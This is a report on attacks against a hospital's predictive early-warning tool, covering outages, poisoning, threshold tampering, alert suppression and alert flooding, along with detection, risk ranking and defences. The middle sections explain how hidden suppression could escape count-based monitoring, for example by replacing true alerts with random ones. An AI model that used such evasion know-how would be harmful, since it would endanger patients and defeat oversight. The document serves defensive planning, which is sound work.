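| Visibility | Usually obvious within hours | Scores keep arriving, so staff may notice nothing |
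| Duration | Until staff restore the service | Until someone discovers the fault and corrects it |
| People affected | Everyone who depends on the tool | Everyone, one group or a single patient |
| Evidence left | A gap in the scores, error messages, perhaps a ransom demand | Altered files or records, and wrong scores that look like ordinary mistakes |
| Recovery | Restore the service and clear the backlog | Find out when the corruption began, restore a clean version and review past decisions |

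The attacker's aim explains much of the difference in visibility. An extortionist wants the hospital to notice the outage, because the hospital won't pay to end a problem it doesn't know about. Someone who wants a particular patient to go untreated needs the tool to look normal until it is too late to help that patient.

Corrupting predictions can take less access than taking the tool offline. A patient can put a sensor on a visitor's wrist without any login, while encrypting the server takes an administrator's rights. But corruption usually takes more knowledge, because the attacker has to find a change that causes the desired error and looks normal. A flood of meaningless messages can stop a server without such planning.

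Partial outages fit the table less well, because a tool that keeps running on old blood results gives wrong scores without any obvious failure.

### What recovery involves

An outage of the ward tool ends when current scores and alerts reach the nurses again. Staff may still have to enter paper notes into the record, but they know when the outage started and stopped. If an attacker corrupts the predictions instead, the hospital has to find out when the corruption started and stopped before it can work out which patients the attack affected.

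The start date also determines which backups are safe. If the hospital keeps 30 daily backups and someone altered the model 60 days ago, all 30 contain the altered model. To find the date, the hospital can run stored inputs through the originally approved version and look for the first day on which the new scores differ from the stored ones. This would reveal an altered model but not false blood results. To find those, the hospital would have to compare its stored results with the laboratory's own copy. Comparing the stored scores with the alerts that the tool sent would reveal a changed threshold.

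Restoring a clean version takes minutes if someone only changed the threshold and the hospital wrote down the approved value. If someone poisoned the training data, the previous model may have the same fault. The vendor then has to identify the false records and train a new model without them.

The last job is to review past decisions. In the illustration, the tool produces about 2.3 million scores in 60 days. At half a second each, one worker program would need about 13 days to recalculate them. Far fewer patients might need checking. If the attack had removed every true alert and no others, about 108 alerts would be missing, and at 20 minutes per patient, staff could read the notes in 36 hours. They would look for patients who still need treatment, and for outcome labels to correct before the next retraining.

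All of this depends on the hospital having kept the inputs, model version and threshold behind each score. Without them, it may have to treat every score from the period as suspect. The same checks are worth doing after a ransomware attack, in case the intruder also changed a setting.

### Is wrong advice worse than no advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the AI did not prompt them. A nurse could start unnecessary treatment after a false alert, or skip a check because no alert came. An outage removes the tool's help, but it does not falsely reassure anyone who knows about it.

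An experiment that compares corruption with an outage needs one group that receives wrong advice and another that receives none. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports an experiment with both groups, involving 243 people recruited online. Participants judged whether each of 60 pictures of tissue samples showed an invented disease, based on which of two cell colours was more common. A simulated AI gave correct advice on 50 pictures and wrong advice on the ten in which 60% of the cells were dark.

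Participants without the AI misclassified 4% of those ten pictures. Participants with the AI misclassified 35%, or 32% if they had read a warning beforehand that AI systems make mistakes. More than 80% of those with the AI said afterwards that they had noticed errors in its advice, so noticing errors was not enough to stop people from following them.

Correct advice did help with another type of picture, in which 40% of the cells were dark. The error rate there was 13% without the AI and 3–5% with it. Averaged over all six types of picture, the error rate still roughly doubled, from about 3% to 6%. The participants were not clinicians, and no real patient depended on their answers, so the effect may be a different size in a hospital.

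The evidence from doctors is less clear. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) studied 13 family doctors in Spain, who held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using deliberately difficult cases. An AI assistant generated possible diagnoses in every consultation, but a random draw determined whether the doctor saw them. Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three answers in 74.6% of consultations when they saw the suggestions, compared with 62.3% when they did not.

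In 98 consultations, the assistant's main suggestion was wrong. The doctor's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 55.8% of cases when the doctor could see it, and in 38.8% when it was hidden. Doctors often made the same mistakes on their own, so the matching errors can't all be blamed on the AI. The difference of 17 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the study doesn't establish that visible suggestions misled the doctors. One of the three researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

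The wrong suggestions in that trial were errors the assistant made on its own. An attacker could choose errors that doctors would rarely make unaided, or that are hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. It also describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the baseline.

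Another baseline is the answer people give before they see the AI's. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray images before and after seeing feedback from an AI. Wrong feedback reduced their accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall. Answering first may have made participants harder to mislead, but a ward nurse who gets no alert may never form an opinion about the patient.

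Some larger reported differences come from comparing wrong advice with correct advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, doctors training in breast imaging chose the right management in 84.0% of cases with a correct estimate and 67.3% with a deliberately wrong one. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the tool was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Part of each difference comes from losing the tool's correct advice, which would also happen in an outage.

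Experience seems to protect people only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong rather than correct, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Because the wrong suggestions came after a run of correct ones, the experiment resembles an attack on a tool that has worked well for years.

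The breast-imaging study also found that wrong estimates mainly affected doctors early in their training. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* measured automation bias with an index in which values above 1 mean that the AI misleads people. The index was 1.4 for medical students and 0.9 for clinicians with at least 11 years of experience. The harm from a corrupted tool could therefore depend on how experienced its users are.

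All these experiments gave people an explicit opinion or risk estimate. None tested nurses whose warning tool had silently stopped sending true alerts. In the illustration, hidden suppression is assumed to lower timely recognition to 50%, which is 15 percentage points below what staff achieve with no tool. That fall is smaller than in the picture experiment and larger than in the radiography study.

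### Extra late recognitions on the ward

The harm in the illustration depends on how many patients deteriorate each day, what share of them the attack affects, how far timely recognition falls, and how long the attack lasts:

extra late recognitions = 3 × share affected × fall in recognition × days

| Scenario in the illustration | Share affected | Timely recognition among those affected | Days | Extra late recognitions |
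|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | All | 80% falls to 65% | 10 | 3 × 0.15 × 10 = 4.5 |
| Hidden suppression, staff over-rely on the tool | All | 80% falls to 50% | 60 | 3 × 0.30 × 60 = 54 |
| Hidden suppression, no over-reliance | All | 80% falls to 65% | 60 | 3 × 0.15 × 60 = 27 |
| Hidden suppression in one group, staff over-rely on the tool | One patient in ten | 80% falls to 50% | 180 | 3 × 0.1 × 0.30 × 180 = 16.2 |

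The hidden attack in the second row does 12 times as much harm as the outage. Over-reliance accounts for a factor of two and the longer duration for a factor of six. Without over-reliance, corruption does more harm than an outage only because it lasts longer. A hospital that cannot change how much its nurses trust the tool can still prevent most of the harm by finding the suppression sooner. If it did so after five days, the total would be 4.5, the same as for the outage.

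An outage can also cause more late recognitions than corrupted predictions. The 10-day outage affects only the alert tool. If ransomware also disabled the records and laboratory systems, and timely recognition fell to 40%, a 24-day outage would cause 3 × 0.40 × 24 = 28.8 extra late recognitions, slightly more than 60 days of hidden suppression would cause without over-reliance.

These sums leave out treatment that patients did not need. *Black Box Warning* describes an older study of automated electrocardiogram readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs to control heart rhythm or prevent clots. A corrupted tool can cause this harm by raising false alerts, but a tool that is offline cannot.

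The calculation also assumes that each attack succeeds, so it gives the harm of an attack and not its likelihood.

### Why hidden suppression could last 60 days

Suppose the illustrative hospital monitors the tool by counting all its alerts. On an average day the tool sends 1.8 true alerts and 19.85 false ones, a total of 21.65. An attacker who removed only the true alerts would reduce the total by about 8%. The daily total varies by more than that, so the hospital would need to combine counts from many days to detect the loss.

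The calculation assumes Poisson variation, the usual model for counts of independent events. Under this model, the standard deviation (a measure of normal variation) is the square root of the expected count. The loss stands out at three standard deviations when:

1.8 × days = 3 × √(21.65 × days)

days = 9 × 21.65 / 1.8² ≈ 60

After 60 days, the hospital would normally have counted about 1,299 alerts, with a standard deviation of 36. The attack would have removed 108, or three standard deviations. Because the count also varies by chance, it would have only about an even chance of falling below the limit by then. A limit of two standard deviations would cut the time to about 27 days, but the count from an undamaged tool would fall below that limit in about one 27-day period in 44.

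A real hospital could take longer because its alerts vary for other reasons. If the number of inpatients fell by 8% in the summer, alerts would fall by about as much without any attack.

The 60-day figure also depends on which alerts disappear. If an attacker raised the threshold until half of all alerts stopped, true and false alike, the total would fall by almost 11 a day, and the drop would stand out within two days. Removing only true alerts is much harder, because the attacker would have to know which patients were deteriorating.

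But an attacker could get nearly the same effect without that knowledge by replacing the real alerts with alerts for randomly chosen patients. With 21.65 random alerts a day among 400 patients, only about 0.16 a day would go to someone who was deteriorating. The total would stay the same, so counting alerts would not reveal the attack. A nurse might still notice that the alerts no longer matched how patients looked.

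A better check is to look at the patients who deteriorated and see whether each one had an alert beforehand. An undamaged tool flags 60% of them, so the chance that it would miss all nine patients who deteriorated over three days is about 1 in 3,800. The 60-day figure is therefore plausible only for a hospital that watches the total and doesn't compare alerts with outcomes. For the better check to work, someone must also review the cases promptly, including those that staff recognised late.

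When the attack affects only one patient in ten, even this check is slow. The share of deteriorating patients whom the tool flags falls from 60% to 54%, and the hospital would need about 600 deteriorating patients, or 200 days, for that fall to reach three standard deviations. The 180-day delay in the harm calculation is therefore plausible, and it is at the low end of what Abtahi and colleagues estimate for poisoned healthcare models. Detecting the attack by counting all alerts would take more than 16 years. The hospital could detect it in weeks by examining only the affected group, but it would first have to suspect that group.

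### False alarms that make staff abandon the tool

An attacker can also make a tool useless by adding alerts. Suppose the attacker raises the illustration's daily false-alarm rate among stable patients from 5% to 30%.

| | Before the attack | After it |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | 397 × 0.05 = 19.85 | 397 × 0.30 = 119.1 |
| True alerts a day | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 1.8 / 21.65 = 8.3% | 1.8 / 120.9 = 1.5% |
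| Alerts to check for each real case | 12 | 67 |

The tool still flags every patient it flagged before. But if each alert takes five minutes to check, daily checking time grows from less than two hours to about ten. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom* describes how nurses tire of false sepsis alerts because they interrupt work for patients who are clearly not at risk. Staff who tire of the alerts may ignore the ward tool altogether, and timely recognition would then fall to 65%, as in an outage.

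The server would still be running, so a monitor that checks only whether scores arrive would report no problem. Nobody would have declared an outage, so the fallback procedure might not start. Nurses on one ward could be ignoring every alert while managers and doctors assumed the nurses were responding.

A sudden rise from 22 to 121 alerts a day would be obvious on the first day. If the attacker raised the number slowly over several months, the change could look like drift, and the hospital might respond by raising the threshold, which would suppress true alerts along with false ones. If this brought the total back to 22 a day and reduced both kinds in the same proportion, only about 0.3 true alerts a day would remain.

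### Classifying attacks that spoil the whole model

False-alarm flooding corrupts the predictions but can lead everyone to stop using the tool. Vassilev and colleagues classify indiscriminate poisoning as an availability attack for this reason. They argue that it degrades the whole model so badly that people effectively can't use it, as with the spam filters that blocked genuine mail.

The classification is less convincing for the poisoned intrusion detectors in industrial plants, also discussed under the same heading. The software would still seem to work, so the corruption would be hidden from the operators and they would have no reason to stop using it.

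For a decision-support tool, asking whether staff know they can't rely on it is more useful than asking whether an attack affects integrity or availability. Staff who know can start the fallback procedure, whatever caused the fault, but otherwise someone has to discover the fault first. Staff can also find out during an attack, for example when nurses notice that most alerts are false. A threat table can list such an attack under both integrity and availability and describe the sign that would make staff stop trusting the tool.

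### Shutting down a corrupted tool

A hospital that discovers wrong predictions may switch the tool off while it investigates, which creates an outage. In the illustration, switching the tool off is better than leaving it on if the attack suppresses all true alerts and staff over-rely on the tool, because timely recognition would rise from 50% to 65%, or by 0.45 patients a day. A ten-day shutdown would still add 4.5 late recognitions compared with a working tool, bringing the total for a 60-day attack to 58.5.

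Switching the tool off could do more harm than the attack if the corruption affected only one patient in ten. The timely recognition rate would be 50% for those patients and 80% for the rest, or 77% overall. Without the tool it would be 65%, with 0.36 more late recognitions a day than under the attack. If the hospital knew which patients the attack affected, it could leave the tool on and have staff check those patients by hand. But just after discovering an attack, it may not know what else the attacker changed.

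The 65% may also be optimistic for the first days after a shutdown. Vicente and Matute switched off the simulated AI after the first 60 pictures and gave participants 25 more. People who had used the AI without a warning still misclassified 24% of the kind of pictures it used to get wrong, compared with 6% of those who had never used it. Among people who had read the warning, the figure was 15%, not significantly different from the unaided group. Vicente and Matute interpret this as people learning the AI's bias. If the same happened on a ward, nurses might keep overlooking the kind of patient they had learned from the tool to consider safe.

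Repairing the tool doesn't guarantee that staff will use it again. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found studies in which trust collapsed after people saw an AI make errors, even though it was performing within the expected range. In the illustration, nurses ignoring the repaired tool for 30 days would cause 13.5 extra late recognitions, three times as many as the 10-day outage.

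An attacker could exploit this caution by falsely telling the hospital that the model has been altered. The hospital couldn't disprove the claim immediately, and if it switched the tool off to check, the message alone would have caused an outage. Suppose the attacker claims to have suppressed all true alerts, and that if this were true, staff would over-rely on the tool. With the illustration's figures, leaving the tool on has the better expected result if the hospital thinks the claim is less than 50% likely to be true. Warning staff to check patients by hand in the meantime would make it safer to leave the tool on, even if the hospital were somewhat more suspicious.

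## Ranking the threats and choosing defences

To rank an attack, a hospital needs to know how many late recognitions it would cause and how likely it is. The usual scoring methods handle likelihood in very different ways.

### Grids, vulnerability scores and attack trees

A likelihood-impact grid, or risk matrix, grades each threat for likelihood and impact, and usually multiplies the two grades. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025), an aviation-safety paper, calls the matrix the most widespread risk management tool and says it is simple to understand.

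*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) uses five-point scales to rate the likelihood and impact of attacks on a healthcare assistant built on a language model. A likelihood of 2 means the attack requires effort, stealth or a partial misconfiguration, and 4 means known techniques exist and moderate defences are in place. An impact of 5 means life-threatening harm or a system-wide failure. On these scales, an outage of the illustrative ward alert tool might score 4 × 5 = 20 and hidden suppression of its alerts 2 × 5 = 10. Both get the top impact rating, although the 10-day outage causes 4.5 late recognitions and the 60-day suppression causes 54. If the team tripled its estimate of how often suppression happens, from 1% to 3% a year, the likelihood would still be "unlikely" and the score would stay at 10.

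*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 problems, including range compression, where very different risks get the same grade, and risk inversion, where the smaller risk gets the higher score. Krisper recommends replacing risk matrices with fully quantitative methods. The wording of a scale can also mislead. The lowest likelihood grade in the healthcare example covers attacks that need insider access, but a hospital has hundreds of insiders, and a nurse needs no special skill to type in a false reading.

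The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a standard way to grade software flaws from 0 to 10. One part of the score, exploitability, measures how easy a flaw is to use:

exploitability = 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × user involvement

Each factor is a fixed number from a published table. A simple attack over a network that needs no login and no help from a user scores 3.89, the maximum. If the attacker needs an administrator's rights, the score falls to 1.23. The full score adds a figure for impact. In the ward illustration, a flood of requests from an infected hospital computer would score 6.5, and changing the threshold with an administrator's login would score 4.9, assuming each severely damages one security property. CVSS does not measure how often anyone attempts the attack or how long the damage lasts.

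An attack tree starts from the attacker's goal and branches into ways of reaching it. Suppose the goal is that a deteriorating patient gets no alert. The attacker can stop the server, raise the threshold, replace the model or alter a blood result, and any one of these is enough. To raise the threshold, the attacker has to get a suitable login and then reach the settings. The support account would appear on three of the four branches, which makes it an obvious place for a defence. The tree only organises the steps, so the team still has to find numbers for them.

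### The March 2026 study of a healthcare assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, took their numbers from CVSS. They modelled a healthcare assistant in which an orchestrator, software that splits requests into tasks, passes work between a language model, patient records and outside tools such as translators. The attacker has three possible goals: to interfere with medical procedures, to leak patient records, or to disrupt access to them. The method has five steps:

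1. Draw a tree for each goal. Every path consists of a precondition, which gives the attacker a foothold, and an execution step that uses it.
2. Give each step the exploitability of a published software flaw that resembles it. Hijacking a user's computer scores 3.89, for example, and intercepting a web session scores 2.22.
3. Where the attacker has a choice, use the score of the easiest option. Where every step is necessary, use the score of the hardest.
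4. Add the impact once, at the goal, so that it doesn't count again at every step.
5. Attach defences to the steps, recalculate the scores, and compare the reductions with the cost of the defences on a scale from 1 to 4.

Without defences, 13 of the 15 branches scored 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that they chose systems that attackers can reach over a network, and gave each goal a severe impact on one security property only. A leaked record and a manipulated treatment therefore have the same impact, 3.60. They consider the change in score after adding defences more useful than the score itself. These are their results for prompt injection:

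| Defences | Exploitability | Full score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 | None |
| Protect users' computers against hijacking | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protect all five ways to get a foothold | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Clean the input and separate data from instructions | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect all five ways and require human approval of high-impact actions | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

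Protecting only users' computers achieves little because the attacker can take the next easiest route. Human approval doesn't lower the score further, because getting a foothold is already the harder step, but according to the paper it is still valuable as a last resort. The best defence also depends on the attack. For attacks on the orchestrator, restricting and checking the tasks it runs reduced exploitability to 1.62, the same score as protecting every entry point.

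Nobody tested these calculations by attacking a working system. For new kinds of attack, the researchers sometimes had to borrow scores from flaws that were only roughly similar. They also treat the execution step as difficult if at least half of the preconditions are difficult, so a path's score can fall even though the attacker has gained options. For example, if an attacker has one easy way in and somebody then discovers two difficult ones, the score falls from 7.5 to 5.9.

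The most important limit for a decision-support tool is that logging, alarms and audits don't change the scores. Nagaraja and Bahsi say that these controls reduce risk by shortening attacks, but leave them out because they don't make it harder for an attack to succeed. In the ward illustration, most of the extra harm from hidden suppression comes from how long it lasts. A hospital that chose defences by these scores alone would have no reason to buy a faster way to detect wrong predictions.

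### Ranking by expected harm

A direct way to rank threats is to multiply the harm of each attack by its yearly probability. The probabilities here are assumed for the ward example.

expected late recognitions a year = yearly probability × late recognitions per event

An outage with a probability of 20% gives 0.20 × 4.5 = 0.9. Broad hidden suppression with a probability of 1% gives 0.01 × 54 = 0.54, so the outage ranks first. Suppression ranks above the outage if its probability is above 0.9 / 54 = 1.67%, or about once in 60 years at one hospital. The same division gives a break-even probability for the other scenarios.

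| Event in the illustration | Late recognitions per event | Yearly probability that gives 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-day outage of the tool | 4.5 | 20% |
| 60-day suppression, staff over-rely on the tool | 54 | 1.67% |
| 60-day suppression, no over-reliance | 27 | 3.3% |
| 24-day ransomware outage that also stops records and laboratory systems | 28.8 | 3.1% |
| 180-day suppression for one patient in ten, staff over-rely on the tool | 16.2 | 5.6% |

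A team may find it easier to judge whether an event's probability is above or below a break-even figure than to estimate that probability from scratch. Precise estimates are not feasible anyway, because distinguishing a yearly probability of 1% from one of 2% by the usual statistical standards would require about 900 hospital-years of records in which every attack had been detected.

The 20% annual probability of a ten-day outage is also doubtful, and may be much too high. After the CrowdStrike failure, only 8% of the disrupted hospital services took more than 48 hours to recover. At 5% a year, the outage would cause 0.225 expected late recognitions, and hidden suppression at 1% would rank first. When plausible changes in the probabilities reverse the ranking, it is sensible to treat the threats as tied and choose between the defences by cost.

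### Why data breaches need a separate scale

Suppose the illustrative hospital has a 10% yearly chance of a breach that exposes 50,000 patients' records, which is 5,000 expected exposures a year. To rank this breach alongside the outage, somebody has to decide how many exposures are as bad as one late recognition. If the number is 10,000, the breach counts as 0.5 late recognitions a year and ranks below hidden suppression. If the number is 1,000, the breach counts as 5 and ranks far above everything else. The ranking would depend almost entirely on this moral judgement.

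Giving both kinds of harm the same impact score, as the healthcare-assistant study does, also implies how much of one equals the other, but less openly. Breaches are better ranked separately, by the number of people affected, how sensitive the data are and whether the data identify anyone. A legal duty to report a breach may add a reason to act, whatever its rank. The hospital can then look for defences that help on both scales. For example, securing the support account would make both data theft and a changed threshold less likely.

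### How often do attackers corrupt predictions?

Outages are well documented. Ransomware attacks on hospitals are common enough for researchers to compile databases of them and estimate deaths. Malicious attacks on predictions are much less well documented. The three confirmed cases of poisoning that Vassilev and colleagues describe involved a chatbot, a spam filter and a malware scanner. Rahi and colleagues observed no attack on a clinical AI system in their study of healthcare attackers. There seems to be no confirmed public case of anyone maliciously changing a hospital tool's predictions, although researchers have shown in experiments that it is possible.

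Incident records don't justify spending a hospital's whole budget on outages, because they leave out attacks that nobody noticed. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a NIST workshop with more than 400 participants, which found that ordinary monitoring of networks, computers and logins may miss changes in a model's behaviour. Investigators may also struggle to reproduce an incident, because some AI systems give different outputs under similar conditions. This second problem matters less for the ward tool, whose model always calculates the same score from the same inputs. The article doesn't estimate how many attacks go unnoticed.

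The lack of confirmed cases is good evidence against frequent attacks only if attacks have a reasonable chance of being noticed and made public. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use such tools and each has a 1% yearly chance of an attack on its predictions, for an average of 50 attacks over five years. If one attack in ten became public, the expected number of reports would be five, and the chance of seeing none would be below 1%. If only one in a hundred became public, the chance of seeing none would be 61%. Ordinary network monitoring includes few of the checks that would reveal hidden suppression.

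But the reply doesn't support any particular probability either, since it would fit one hidden attack as well as a thousand. There is also reason to expect few such attacks, because extortionists make money from damage that the victim can see, and few people gain anything from secretly making a ward tool miss patients at random. A low figure such as 1% seems a reasonable assumption for broad suppression. False readings from insiders and patients could be more common, because they take little effort and affect so few people that nobody would report them as attacks.

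### Matching defences to attacks

A defence helps only against attacks that depend on what it restricts or checks. The table applies ten common defences to the ward illustration.

| Defence | Attacks it addresses | Reason to expect it to work | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Theft of records, changed threshold | In Nagaraja and Bahsi's model, it cuts a malicious user's exploitability from 2.84 to 1.23 | Misuse of rights that a job requires |
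| Separate vendor access | Six threats that use the support account | A forgotten vendor account opened the way into McHire | A bad model that the vendor delivers itself |
| Query limits | Model extraction, membership inference | Some attacks need hundreds or thousands of queries | A simple model that 21 queries can copy |
| Differential privacy | Membership inference, some reconstruction | A mathematical guarantee | Theft of the stored records |
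| Input plausibility checks | Impossible readings, extreme training records | A range check rejects a heart rate of 5,000 | False values that could be true |
| Data provenance | Altered results, false outcome labels | The vendor can find and remove everything one login entered | A false label until somebody suspects its author |
| Signed models | Altered or replaced model file | The signature no longer matches the file | A model poisoned before signing |
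| Replay of known cases | Altered model, threshold or gap rule | The same inputs should always give the same result | Rare triggers, false inputs |
| Computation limits | Energy-latency attacks | A limit per sender stops one sender from filling the queue | Many senders, or costly data in real records |
| Rollback | Altered model or settings | Restores a known version in minutes | Corruption older than the saved versions |

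Least privilege means that each person or program has only the rights its work requires. NIST extends this to machines and suggests separate identities for the training process, the scoring service and the software that monitors the model. In the ward illustration, the login that reads patient records should not be able to change the threshold. The vendor needs separate accounts for delivering models and for repairs, and the hospital can keep the repair account disabled until something breaks.

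Differential privacy adds calibrated noise, usually during training. In its strict form, it guarantees that one record can change the chance of any result by only a limited factor:

chance with the record ≤ e^ε × chance without it

A smaller ε gives more privacy. A positive result from the membership test described earlier multiplied the odds of membership by ten, which would raise a person's chance of membership from 50% to 91%. With ε = 1, no test could multiply the odds by more than 2.7, so a positive result would raise the same person's chance to at most 73%.

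The hospital has to ask what counts as a record. If the vendor's training data have one record per patient per day, a patient who stays a week has seven records, and the factor for all of them together is e^7, or about 1,100. A factor that large gives hardly any protection, so the guarantee should cover each patient's complete data. The noise also makes the model less accurate, probably most for patients with rare conditions, because the model has few similar examples to learn from.

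Plausibility checks can harm patients if the tool discards unusual values. A rule that rejected every heart rate above 180 would remove some true readings from very sick people. It is safer to keep the value, flag it and ask for a second measurement. For blood results, comparing the record with the laboratory's copy is a stronger check because it also catches false values that look plausible.

To sign a model, the vendor uses a secret key to calculate a code from the file. The hospital checks the code with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the file. A successful check proves that the file came from the vendor, but not that the model is good. The threshold and the rule for filling gaps remain unprotected unless the hospital signs those too.

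Replay means running stored cases through the whole tool and comparing the results with the approved ones. If an attack affects a type of patient who accounts for one in ten deterioration cases, 30 randomly chosen deterioration cases have a 96% chance of including at least one affected case. If that type accounts for only one in a thousand, the hospital would need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance. The cases should stay secret, because an attacker who knew them could make the altered model treat them correctly. Each replay should run from the start of data preparation through to the alert, or the test would miss a changed gap rule or threshold.

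An approved update changes the model's scores, so the hospital has to store new expected results each time. If it accepts them without checking whether the new model still flags patients who deteriorated, a poisoned model's scores become the standard for later tests.

Computation limits also help against accidents. NIST warns of a self-inflicted denial of service, in which uncontrolled rounds of model updates use up the system's capacity. Rollback depends on keeping old versions for long enough. Keeping twelve monthly copies as well as the daily ones, each with its threshold and settings, would take little space.

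### Keep running, warn or shut down

The decision to switch off a tool that gives wrong scores depends on how many patients the fault affects. If staff over-rely on the ward tool, timely recognition falls from 80% to 50% among the affected patients:

recognition with the tool on = 80% − (30% × share affected)

Recognition is 65% without the tool, so shutting it down is better only if the fault affects more than half of the patients. If the hospital isn't sure, it can multiply the suspected share by the probability that the suspicion is correct. A 60% chance that an attack affects 70% of patients gives 42%, which is below half, so on these figures the tool should stay on with a warning.

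Without over-reliance, recognition among the affected patients would fall only to 65%, and leaving the tool on would never be worse than switching it off. A warning that stopped staff from trusting the lack of an alert could provide much of this benefit. But a general warning barely helped in Vicente and Matute's experiment, so a useful one would give nurses a specific instruction, such as to measure every patient at fixed times whether or not there is an alert.

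| What the hospital finds | First response |
|---|---|
| The laboratory feed has stopped | Keep running, show the age of each result, telephone for urgent ones |
| Replay fails for one known group | Keep running, warn staff, check that group by hand |
| Replay fails for most cases and a clean version is ready | Roll back, replay the cases again, then resume |
| Replay fails for most cases and no clean version is ready | Shut down and start the fallback procedure |
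| An intruder is still active on the server | Disconnect the server, even if the scores look right |

The last case overrides the calculation because the intruder could be copying records or preparing another change. But if the tool shut down automatically whenever a signature check failed, anyone able to change one character of the model file could cause an outage. Loading the last approved version instead would avoid this, as long as the attacker can't change that version too.

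### What a fallback procedure contains

A fallback procedure tells staff what to do when the tool is unavailable or they no longer trust it. For the ward illustration, it should cover:

- Authority. A named person on every shift can declare the fallback, including at night, without waiting for the vendor.
- Communication. The announcement goes out by telephone or in person, because the attack may also have disabled the screens and email.
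- Checks. Nurses calculate a simple early-warning score on paper from pulse, breathing and oxygen. The procedure states how often, for whom, and which score means that they should call a doctor.
- Results. The laboratory telephones dangerous values to the ward instead of relying on the electronic feed.
- Records. Staff write down measurements with their times, so that the hospital can enter them later and correct the outcome labels.
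- Return. Somebody replays known cases, clears old scores from the screens and tells every ward when it can use the tool again.

The team should calculate whether staff have time for the checks. At three minutes per patient, one round of all 400 inpatients takes 20 staff hours, and a round every four hours takes 120 hours a day. Checking only the 100 patients at highest risk every four hours would take 30 hours a day.

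Nurses could choose those 100 from the tool's last scores after an ordinary outage, but not after an attack on the predictions, because those scores may have hidden the patients who need checking. Nurses would then have to rely on their own judgement and fresh measurements. A procedure written only for outages could therefore send staff to the wrong beds. Rehearsing for both cases would show how long the checks take and whether everyone hears the announcement.

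### Comparing two defences

Suppose the illustrative hospital can afford one improvement this year. A better fallback procedure would raise timely recognition during outages from 65% to 72%. Weekly replay tests would shorten broad hidden suppression from 60 days to 7.

| | Better fallback | Replay tests |
|---|---|---|
| Late recognitions per event now | 3 × 0.15 × 10 = 4.5 | 3 × 0.30 × 60 = 54 |
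| Late recognitions per event afterwards | 3 × 0.08 × 10 = 2.4 | 3 × 0.30 × 7 = 6.3 |
| Assumed yearly probability | 20% | 1% |
| Expected saving per year | 2.1 × 0.20 = 0.42 | 47.7 × 0.01 = 0.48 |

The replay tests save slightly more than the fallback even though the outage ranks as the greater risk, so the greatest risk isn't necessarily the one that spending reduces most. But the difference of 0.06 is far too small to settle the choice. The fallback saves more if the yearly probability of suppression is below 0.88%. It also saves more if staff don't over-rely on the tool or if the tests detect only half of the attacks, because either would cut the saving from replay to about 0.24. If ten-day outages happen in only 5% of years, the fallback saves about 0.11 and replay is clearly better.

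The effort each defence requires is a better basis for choosing between them. Once set up, replay tests run automatically, while a fallback needs training and rehearsals on every ward. But the fallback also works after accidental failures, and it makes shutting down a corrupted tool less harmful. If it raises recognition from 65% to 72%, shutting down becomes the better choice when the fault affects more than 27% of patients, instead of 50%.

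Protecting logins is a third option. If it reduced the probability of both outages and suppression by a third, it would prevent (0.9 + 0.54) / 3 = 0.48 expected late recognitions a year, as many as the replay tests, and would also make breaches less likely. A one-third reduction is optimistic for outages, since a supplier's failure or a flood of requests can cause one without a hospital login.

### NIST's draft controls for predictive AI

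NIST is preparing a more official list of defences as control overlays. An overlay selects security controls from NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53, and adapts them to one kind of system. To build the overlay for predictive AI, NIST matches the attacks in its taxonomy to controls, identifies the controls an organisation should already have, and adds guidance for machine learning.

The January 2026 outline discusses 11 example controls, six of which go beyond the baseline for moderate-impact systems. Under the outline, organisations should scan for vulnerabilities when they deploy a system, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at regular intervals. They should also set quality measures, including resilience against known attacks, and not deploy a model that fails them. Another control covers commands hidden in incoming data. Even a command that can't run may produce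 a response that helps the attacker plan the next attempt.

NIST lists 48 more controls for possible inclusion, among them input validation, provenance, integrity checks, differential privacy and fail-safe procedures. Some of these are among the most important defences for the ward tool, but the outline only names them. NIST also expects automated monitoring to identify attempts at poisoning and evasion, which is optimistic for a false blood result that looks like another patient's true one. Neither list includes controls for backup and recovery, presumably because NIST assumes the organisation's general security programme covers them. A hospital should check that its programme covers the model, the threshold and the other settings.

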